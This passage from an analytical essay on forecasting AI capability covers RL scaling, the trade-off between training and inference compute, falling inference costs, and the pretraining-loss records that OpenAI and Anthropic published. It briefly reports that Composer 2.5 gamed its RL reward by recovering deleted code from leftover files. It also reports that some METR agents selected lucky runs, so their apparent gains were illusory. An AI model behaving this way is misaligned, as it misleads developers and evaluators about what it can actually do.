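A company could soften the slowdown by moving compute into RL from its other research and development. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Moving some of the rest would help only until it ran out. Better methods could help for longer. If RL methods became three times as efficient every year, fourfold growth in physical compute would have the effect of twelvefold growth, and the yearly gain in the example would be 16 points instead of 9. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that better data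 and algorithms, rather than compute, produced most of the early progress in reasoning models. If so, the end of the catch-up would matter less than the table suggests.

### Harder and longer tasks

The main reply to the catch-up argument is that developers can change the training problems as the model improves. A fixed set becomes less useful over time, because the model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt. Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling just by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. New and harder tasks might raise it much further.

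Developers believe this. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025), Patel and AJ expected companies to use RL in hundreds of specialised areas, including ones where another model has to grade the answers against a written list of criteria. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (August 2026), Willison quoted Meta as saying it had greatly increased training compute for coding and diversified its RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

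The most detailed example comes from Cursor, whose model began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the developers selected and created harder ones as training went on. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2 and was substantially better, although both started from the same open model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor also changed its training methods, so the new tasks may explain only part of the improvement. Better pretraining also mattered. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the loss through further pretraining on code improved the results of RL.

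The 2026 evidence shows that RL kept working at larger scales, but it doesn't refute Ord's argument. Ord assumes that gains follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required. New tasks would change the forecast if they made the line steeper or kept it straight for longer. A developer could test this by training two copies of one base model with the same compute, one on an old set of tasks and the other on a new set, then comparing their results on tasks from neither set.

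Making good tasks also gets harder as models improve. Composer 2.5 sometimes earned the reward by recovering a deleted feature from traces in leftover files instead of doing the intended work. Patel and AJ point out that long tasks slow down every round of training and need simulated computers that run reliably for hours.

Longer tasks also use up compute. If a developer's RL budget grows fourfold in a year while the average attempt becomes ten times longer, the model gets 60% fewer attempts. With pass-or-fail rewards, the maximum information it can get from them also falls by 60%, and it gets much less than the maximum if it rarely succeeds at the longer tasks. Longer tasks can still be worthwhile because they teach skills that short ones can't, but developers then depend much more on feedback that shows where in an attempt the model went wrong.

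## How capability grows with inference compute

RL is a one-time cost for each model, while inference compute is a cost every time the model works on a task. More inference compute can improve the result without further training, so the same model can look weak or strong depending on how much its user spends on inference.

### Ways to spend more

A user can spend extra tokens on one longer chain of thought, or on repeated sampling, where a checker picks out an attempt that works.

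Whether one long attempt or many short ones work better depends on the problem. Suppose a model can generate 64,000 tokens in total. If the solution takes 10,000 tokens of connected reasoning, none of sixteen 4,000-token attempts can finish, but one long attempt might succeed. If 4,000 tokens are enough and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of the sixteen will succeed 97% of the time.

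Search combines the two. The model generates several possible next steps, assesses them and continues from the most promising, so it can drop a bad idea before spending the compute to complete it. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has used a simple form of search. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein explained that in many of its setups a model proposes several actions, reviews them and chooses the best.

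A team of agents can divide a project into parts and work on them at the same time. This helps most when the parts are independent, because the agents then use fewer tokens explaining their work to each other.

### Why a bridge needs a budget

Each trained model has a curve of capability against inference compute, because the amount of compute it uses affects its performance. The table shows invented success rates for two models at three levels of inference compute.

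| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| 1 million | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| 10 million | 40% | 66% | 26 points |

Each model has one pretraining loss but three success rates. A bridge from loss to capability that gives one capability level for each loss must use a single row of the table, and the choice of row changes how much capability a lower loss appears to add. A forecaster could also fix the budget in dollars, or as a fraction of what a person would charge for the task. These budgets diverge over time as tokens get cheaper and models take on longer tasks.

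### The first measurements

Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs searched through possible moves before choosing one. A program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

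Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The same year, Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference compute could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra pretraining was the better use of compute.

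OpenAI's o1 then made longer reasoning part of a commercial product. Its score in competition mathematics rose about 30 points with each tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on similar problems, and for several OpenAI models on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For other combinations of model and test, scores rose more slowly or levelled off below 80%.

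### Larger budgets on harder tasks

The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the most detailed curves for recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit answers repeatedly, but they learned whether each answer was right in only half of the attempts.

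The table compares scores at the usual budget for each benchmark with scores at the largest budget tested. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
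| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gains about as much as FrontierMath per tenfold increase in budget. Its gain in the fourth column looks small only because its usual budget is already close to the largest one tested. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems.

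Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. Across the benchmarks, newer models gained mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. They used fewer tokens on some kinds of task but not on others. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

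They also tested dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts instead of using them all on one long attempt. The share of tasks with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models benefited less from the split, and some did worse on FrontierMath.

These scores are somewhat generous because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify the correct one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

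### Training a model that will make many attempts

A developer who knows that a model will make many attempts may want to train it differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add the number of attempts, k, to a scaling law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the average of −log pass@k on a task, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to succeed at least once in k attempts. The other letters are constants fitted to data. Because the compute used per attempt is proportional to N, halving N doubles the number of attempts possible with a fixed amount of inference compute.

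The usual guide to model size is the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is meant to minimise pretraining loss for a given amount of training compute. Roberts and colleagues fitted their law to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters, and it favoured much smaller models trained on much more text.

They checked this by comparing trained models at equal training and inference budgets. On simple reasoning questions, the best small model, with 37 million parameters, scored 57.9%, while the best model from the conventional range, with 901 million, scored 18.4%. The inference budget allowed 27 attempts by the small model but only one by the large model. To use the same training compute, the small model had to be trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. Small models scored higher on all eight sets of tasks, although on some of them both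 scores were below 2%.

The 37-million-parameter model almost certainly had the higher pretraining loss, because it was so far from the ratio that minimises loss. Ranking the two models by loss would therefore have put them in the wrong order. A forecaster could correct for this by accounting for model size and inference budget, but companies often don't publish their models' sizes.

It is unclear how far the result applies to leading models. All the models in the experiment were small, the questions had short answers, and a correct attempt counted even if nobody could have identified it as correct. The advantage remained, slightly weaker, after supervised fine-tuning, but the experiment did not include RL.

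### An exchange rate between training and inference

If a model can make up for less training with more inference, there should be a rate at which one replaces the other. Suppose that, over some range, a capability score S rises by p points for each tenfold increase in training compute T, and by q points for each tenfold increase in inference compute I:

S = a + p·log₁₀ T + q·log₁₀ I

If a tenfold cut in training compute lowers a model's score by p points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute raises it by q points, then making up the loss takes p/q tenfold increases in inference compute. With this exchange rate written as r = p/q, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10^r times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

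In Jones's board-game result, 15 times more search makes up for 10 times less training, which gives r ≈ 1.2. Ord's rounder figures, 1,000 times more inference for 100 times less training, give r = 1.5. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that r was between 1 and 2.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of r, about 1.4. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, models with more training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. These token counts imply an r of about 1.2, not 1.4. The models also differ in more than training compute, so some of the gap may come from better methods.

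Counting tokens also overstates the extra inference compute if the model trained with less compute is smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about 3.2 times smaller, and each token takes proportionally less compute to generate. Generating 14 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute, which lowers r to about 0.7. An exchange rate is therefore hard to use unless it specifies whether it refers to tokens or compute.

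Suppose a developer can train a model with 100 billion parameters using 10^25 operations, or one with 316 billion parameters using 10^26. The larger model answers a question with 2,000 tokens. The smaller one needs 15 times as many, or 30,000, to do equally well.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| One answer | 6 × 10^15 operations | 1.3 × 10^15 operations |

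The smaller model takes 9 × 10^25 fewer operations to train than the larger one but 4.7 × 10^15 more for each answer, so their total compute is equal after about 19 billion answers. A service with a billion users would reach that number after 19 questions per user, so it should train the larger model. A laboratory with a few thousand very hard questions should use the smaller model and run it for longer on each one.

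### Where the exchange rate stops working

The formula assumes that more inference keeps adding the same number of points. With repeated sampling, this requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Brown and colleagues found that when models had no automatic checker, results from choosing the most common answer or using a learned scorer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they were not.

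Even with feedback, gains eventually flatten. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year examined, and the model that used the most tokens often did not score highest. The number of tokens that models can use productively has grown over time on most of the benchmarks, so a limit measured on one generation of models may be too low for the next.

The rate also depends on how well the model can use extra tokens. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had nine times more training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more per token, so a single rate for all tasks would hide this difference between the two tests.

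Extra spending on inference may not help if a model is too weak for the task. METR (2026) gave agents large budgets for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the improvements disappeared when METR measured them again, because the agents had only picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

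METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more per dollar than the agent. It estimated that experienced contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, and that the agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. Most of the agents' spending went on running experiments, so this tests total spending more than inference compute. But the agents did best relative to people at small budgets, as we would expect from diminishing returns.

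Longer reasoning barely reduces some weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in only 86% of the groups.

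Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because a chain of thought can only work with what the model has taken from the picture, so a model that has missed a mug can't correct its count through careful arithmetic. The models in this test had no tools for enlarging or measuring parts of an image, so the result doesn't rule out gains from other ways of using inference compute on pictures.

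### How much recent progress inference spending bought

If users have to spend ever more to benefit from new models, progress could slow when the bills become too large. Ord thinks this is already a serious concern. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably started from. The first column of gains below compares the two at the same number of tokens, and the second shows what Sonnet 3.7 gained by reasoning for longer.

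| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gain credited to inference compute also depended on RL, which taught the model to use chains of thought up to 30 times longer. The earlier model would probably have gained much less from the same number of tokens. Any division of the gain between RL and inference compute is therefore partly a matter of definition. Two Epoch AI researchers used the same data and credited RL with about half of the gain. They compared the models with hidden reasoning turned off, but even then Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the earlier model's. Ord's figures still show that users had to pay for most of the improvement each time they used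 the model.

METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the agent completes half the time. Ord's later *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour, similar to a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 was $350 an hour at its full time horizon. Ord concluded that rising spending partly drives the growth in time horizons, but warned that the chart probably overstated the prices of the OpenAI models.

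Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer tasks naturally cost more, for people as well as for AI. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $3 and an eight-hour task for $24, while an engineer would charge $120 and $960. The agent costs eight times as much for the longer task, but its price is 2.5% of the engineer's for both. Greenblatt would count the extra spending as inference scaling only if that percentage rose, and suspects that most progress during 2025 did not require such a rise. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception.

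Greenblatt illustrated the argument with invented data, but Redwood Research later analyzed METR's actual results. For tasks near each model's time horizon, successful attempts by recent models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this percentage had not risen as models improved. When spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months, barely slower than without the limit.

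The analysis also identifies a problem with Ord's method, which divides the budget a model needs to reach its time horizon by the length of that horizon. Success on much longer tasks also raises the measured horizon, so the budget has to be large enough for those tasks too. GPT-5's median cost for a successful task of one to two hours was $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

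Redwood Research's figures probably somewhat understate agents' costs, because agents are more likely to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Counting failed attempts raised the costs for some models, but costs still showed no upward trend. Rein similarly estimated in September 2025 that METR's limit of about 8 million tokens made agents at least ten times cheaper than human experts on longer tasks.

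For agents on METR's tasks, the evidence therefore favours Redwood Research's position. Ord's first argument still holds for the original step from ordinary models to reasoning models, which made the same exam questions more expensive to answer. Forecasters also need to account for inference compute, even though its cost is a stable share of what a human would cost. If that share is 3% and a human costs $120 an hour, inference costs $3.60 for a one-hour task and $144 for a 40-hour task, so a forecast that held the budget at $3.60 per task would miss much of the progress.

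### The falling price of a fixed score

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly after a model first reaches it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reached a similar estimate and used it to argue that the inference cost burden Ord describes is temporary. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price was falling by a factor of 13 per year.

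Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely with the method. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index fell by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average gave 32,000-fold, or 27-fold after excluding the group of models that included the unusually expensive o1.

Several improvements lower the price of reaching a given level of capability. Smaller models learn to match older, larger ones, often by training on their answers. Better chips and software make tokens cheaper to produce, and newer models may need fewer of them. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold.

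We can use these rates to estimate roughly how much sooner extra spending can make a capability available. Suppose a user pays 100 times the normal price to reach some score today. If the price of that score falls by a factor of 13 each year, it will drop to the normal price in about 1.8 years. If it falls by a factor of five each year, that will take about 2.9 years. Forecasters who track only the best available score will therefore see a capability much earlier than those who track when it becomes cheap enough for ordinary use.

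The cost of doing real work with AI may fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Epoch AI points out that small models trained on the answers of larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as capable general agents, however well they are trained.

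## Loss and capability in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

The controlled experiments on loss and capability used small models, and the companies that build the largest models kept their pretraining losses secret until late 2026. On November 22 of that year, OpenAI published the losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and on December 4 Anthropic responded by publishing its own, going back to the first Claude. These records cover the models that forecasts are about, though neither comes from a controlled experiment.

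### What the two companies measured

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on code from its internal repository, which it keeps out of training. Private code suits this test because it has no copies online that could end up in training data. OpenAI's researchers relied on the test well before the company published results. A page of notes titled *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code).

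Anthropic also uses its own code. OpenAI's losses fall from about 0.99 to 0.732 and Anthropic's from 0.313 to 0.225. These values don't show whose models predict code better, because some code is easier to predict than other code and the companies use different units. The units alone could account for the roughly threefold gap. If a token of code averages 3.6 characters, for example, then 0.90 nats per token equals 0.25 nats per character. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

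Anthropic measures capability with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has also used it to score OpenAI's models. The scores are close to the public ones. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, while Anthropic gives them 142.5 and 149. Small differences mean little, because Anthropic sometimes changes the set of tests behind the index. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25, and that all the values on the new chart had shifted slightly.

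### Different scores at the same loss

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values in both companies' charts. The models from 2024 and early 2025 show how far capability can move while loss stays still:

| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
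| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss. If both started from the same base model, as SemiAnalysis reported, the equal losses are no surprise. The comparison rules out a bridge that assigns one capability level to each loss, but it can't separate the three hypotheses, because all of them allow RL to improve a given base model.

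GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a better test of whether loss matters, since neither went through the large-scale RL that produced o1. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. This fits hypotheses 1 and 2, under which a lower loss still helps when RL is equal, and counts against hypothesis 3, though it is only one pair of models.

The same pair can be used to estimate roughly how large a fall in loss would match the gain from RL. If a fall of 0.028 adds 10 points, pretraining alone would have needed a fall of about 0.043 to match o1's gain over GPT-4o, and about 0.062 to match o3's 22-point gain. At the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before 2026, that would have taken about two years for o1 and nearly three for o3.

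GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Hypothesis 3 and unequal RL explain this equally well. To tell which is right, we would need a model that combined GPT-4.5's base with o3's RL. Hypothesis 1 predicts that it would score 137 + 22 = 159, and the version of hypothesis 2 in which better base models gain more predicts a higher score. A score below o3's 149 would be evidence for hypothesis 3. The closest model on OpenAI's chart may be GPT-5.5, which by Mowshowitz's reading had a similar loss to GPT-4.5. But GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, after OpenAI had also changed its RL, so its score can't show which explanation is right.

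Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Claude Sonnet models, with no visible change in loss. Most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. The earlier gain of 2.9 points is small enough that a different choice of tests might have changed it noticeably.

### When both measures moved

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Loss then fell quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

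In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models after the break, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. METR also found no comparable speed-up in ECI.

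By the scores in Anthropic's charts, OpenAI's models also improved faster while loss stayed flat than while it fell. From GPT-4o to o3, with loss flat, they gained 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, they gained 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, while loss fell by 0.141.

This fits poorly with the simplest form of hypothesis 1, in which each 0.01 fall in loss always adds the same number of points and RL adds a fixed bonus. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.141 should add about 50 points and take GPT-6.2 Astra to 199 without any further gain from RL. Even if GPT-4.5's true lead over GPT-4o was 7 points instead of 10, the prediction is 184. Astra's actual score of 176.4 may be a little low, because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public settings and Claude in its best internal ones. More likely, the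 same fall in loss on this code now adds fewer index points than it did in 2025, or there are too few models to estimate the slope reliably.

The decline in loss sped up less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, counting unreleased models, by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, which is about 2.4 times as fast. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) cites a METR estimate that the capability of Anthropic's models was growing at 1.9 times its historical rate, so improvements in loss and capability may have accelerated by similar amounts at Anthropic.

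Anthropic's chart has enough recent models to compare loss and capability within one company and a few months:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
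| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among these seven models, the correlation between loss and AECI is −0.95, and each 0.01 drop in loss corresponds to about 5.6 more AECI points. But AECI correlates just as strongly with the month (0.96), and Anthropic improved its other methods over the same months. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost no change in loss. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the unreleased August model despite having a higher loss, though by less than two points.

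Over a longer period, the two companies' records look similar. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 16% and AECI rose by 49 points. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 15% and AECI also rose by 49 points. Percentages avoid the problem of different units, but not that of different code. OpenAI gained 22 of its 49 points before its loss changed, so a forecaster who had used the overall ratio of AECI gain to loss reduction in April 2025 would have missed all 22.

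The records aren't enough to determine how much of the 2026 progress came from lower loss. Companies were also doing more RL, letting models reason for longer, changing their training data and giving models better tools. These changes happened over the same period, so a regression on a handful of models can't separate their effects. A company could get much closer to an answer by applying the same current RL to an old base model and a new one, then publishing the scores.

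### Why loss fell so quickly in 2026

Under the usual scaling law, steady growth in compute should reduce loss by smaller and smaller amounts, so something else would have to explain a sevenfold acceleration.

Several years of pretraining gains may have arrived together. While OpenAI was building reasoning models on an existing base, its researchers could still find better data and pretraining methods, but these would not appear in the record until OpenAI trained a new base model for release. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, is direct evidence that OpenAI could already do better than the base models it used in most of its products, though only with a larger model. This improvement accounts for 0.028 of the 0.143 fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about a fifth. Improvements that OpenAI had tested only in small experiments could account for more.

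If this is the main explanation, the recent rate will not last, just as the first rapid expansion of RL could not. A forecaster who accepts this explanation might instead use the average over the whole record, which is a fall in loss of about 0.057 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra four years later.

AI may also have accelerated pretraining research. OpenAI says its coding agent Codex contributed to pretraining insights, according to 虎嗅网. If AI did accelerate the research, the faster rate could continue or even increase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

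Part of the acceleration could instead come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by about 5% even when the model predicts the code equally well. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. The loss would have improved during the stretch that looks flat, and the change in 2026 would look less sudden. But this switch can't explain the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came later.

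OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Because every model sees the same text, an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses together and has less effect on the differences between them. Ord noted that loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on text in general, because companies have been putting more emphasis on code in training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found little sign of this in models with downloadable weights. It measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text barely changed the main result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could still differ, since both companies sell coding agents and have a strong reason to train heavily on code.

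Anthropic's record also steepens in 2026, on different code, which makes measurement error alone a less likely explanation. But both companies may have shifted towards training on code, which would affect both records.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Neither company has published that chart, but Anthropic disclosed something close to it. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier of capability.

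Outsiders had assumed the training runs were much larger. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains the difference by saying that better algorithms now contribute so much that total training compute is a far worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

This creates a serious problem for any bridge that starts from physical compute. Suppose a company trains one model a year with 5 × 10^25 operations, and its methods become five times as efficient each year. A bridge based on physical compute predicts no progress. Effective compute grows from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 and then to 1.25 × 10^27 operations, so a bridge based on effective compute predicts steady progress. But that prediction depends almost entirely on the efficiency estimate, which is much harder to check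 than a count of chips.

Estimates of how much compute a fall in loss represents are uncertain because they depend on the assumed scaling law. Loss fell from 0.250 for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, released about three months later. Under the 2020 scaling law, with no floor and an exponent of 0.05, that fall is equivalent to using 2.9 times as much compute. With an assumed floor of 0.20 and an exponent of 0.15, it is equivalent to using about 7 times as much.

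Anthropic is not the only developer to have made large gains in efficiency. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small AI developer matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. This run used around half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about $500,000. With ten times as much compute, Magic's model predicted text better than every public base model.

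Compute still matters to forecasts, but the size of a company's largest training run is no longer a good measure of it. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A forecaster could therefore track a company's total compute and estimate how quickly the company turns it into better methods, but that estimate adds another uncertain step to predicting capability from compute.

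The disclosure also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, and a law based only on that threshold could miss some of the most capable ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Despite these complications, Pachocki thinks loss is the best single indicator of where AI is heading. The argument starts from the fact that a better predictor can compress text into less space, since an efficient encoding stores a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 nats corresponds to 1.30 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 nats to 1.10 bits. To save those 0.2 bits per token, Astra has to find patterns in the code that GPT-4o missed, and later stages of training can then use that understanding.

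Loss also has practical advantages. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't have a maximum score, as benchmarks do. A company can measure loss before starting RL and get early warning of abilities it hasn't yet tested for.

Pachocki associates certain losses on OpenAI's code with new abilities:

| Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
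| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The last row is a forecast, and its timing depends on which rate continues. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would go from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026 to 0.70 in 2.5 months and 0.68 in 4 months. Reaching those levels would take 7 and 11 months at the four-year average rate, and about 17 and 28 months at the rate before 2026.

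The thresholds are weaker evidence than they appear. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing both. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The models that reached 0.76 also had much more RL and inference compute than GPT-4o. Lower loss may have been necessary for the mathematical results, but the evidence doesn't show what a base model at 0.76 could do with o1's training, or what one at 0.90 could do with the training OpenAI uses now. A forecast for the 0.68 to 0.70 range therefore has to assume that the later stages of training keep improving too.

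### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki published the record partly to support a proposal for slowing AI development when necessary. Under the proposal, companies would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to basing limits on loss for three reasons.

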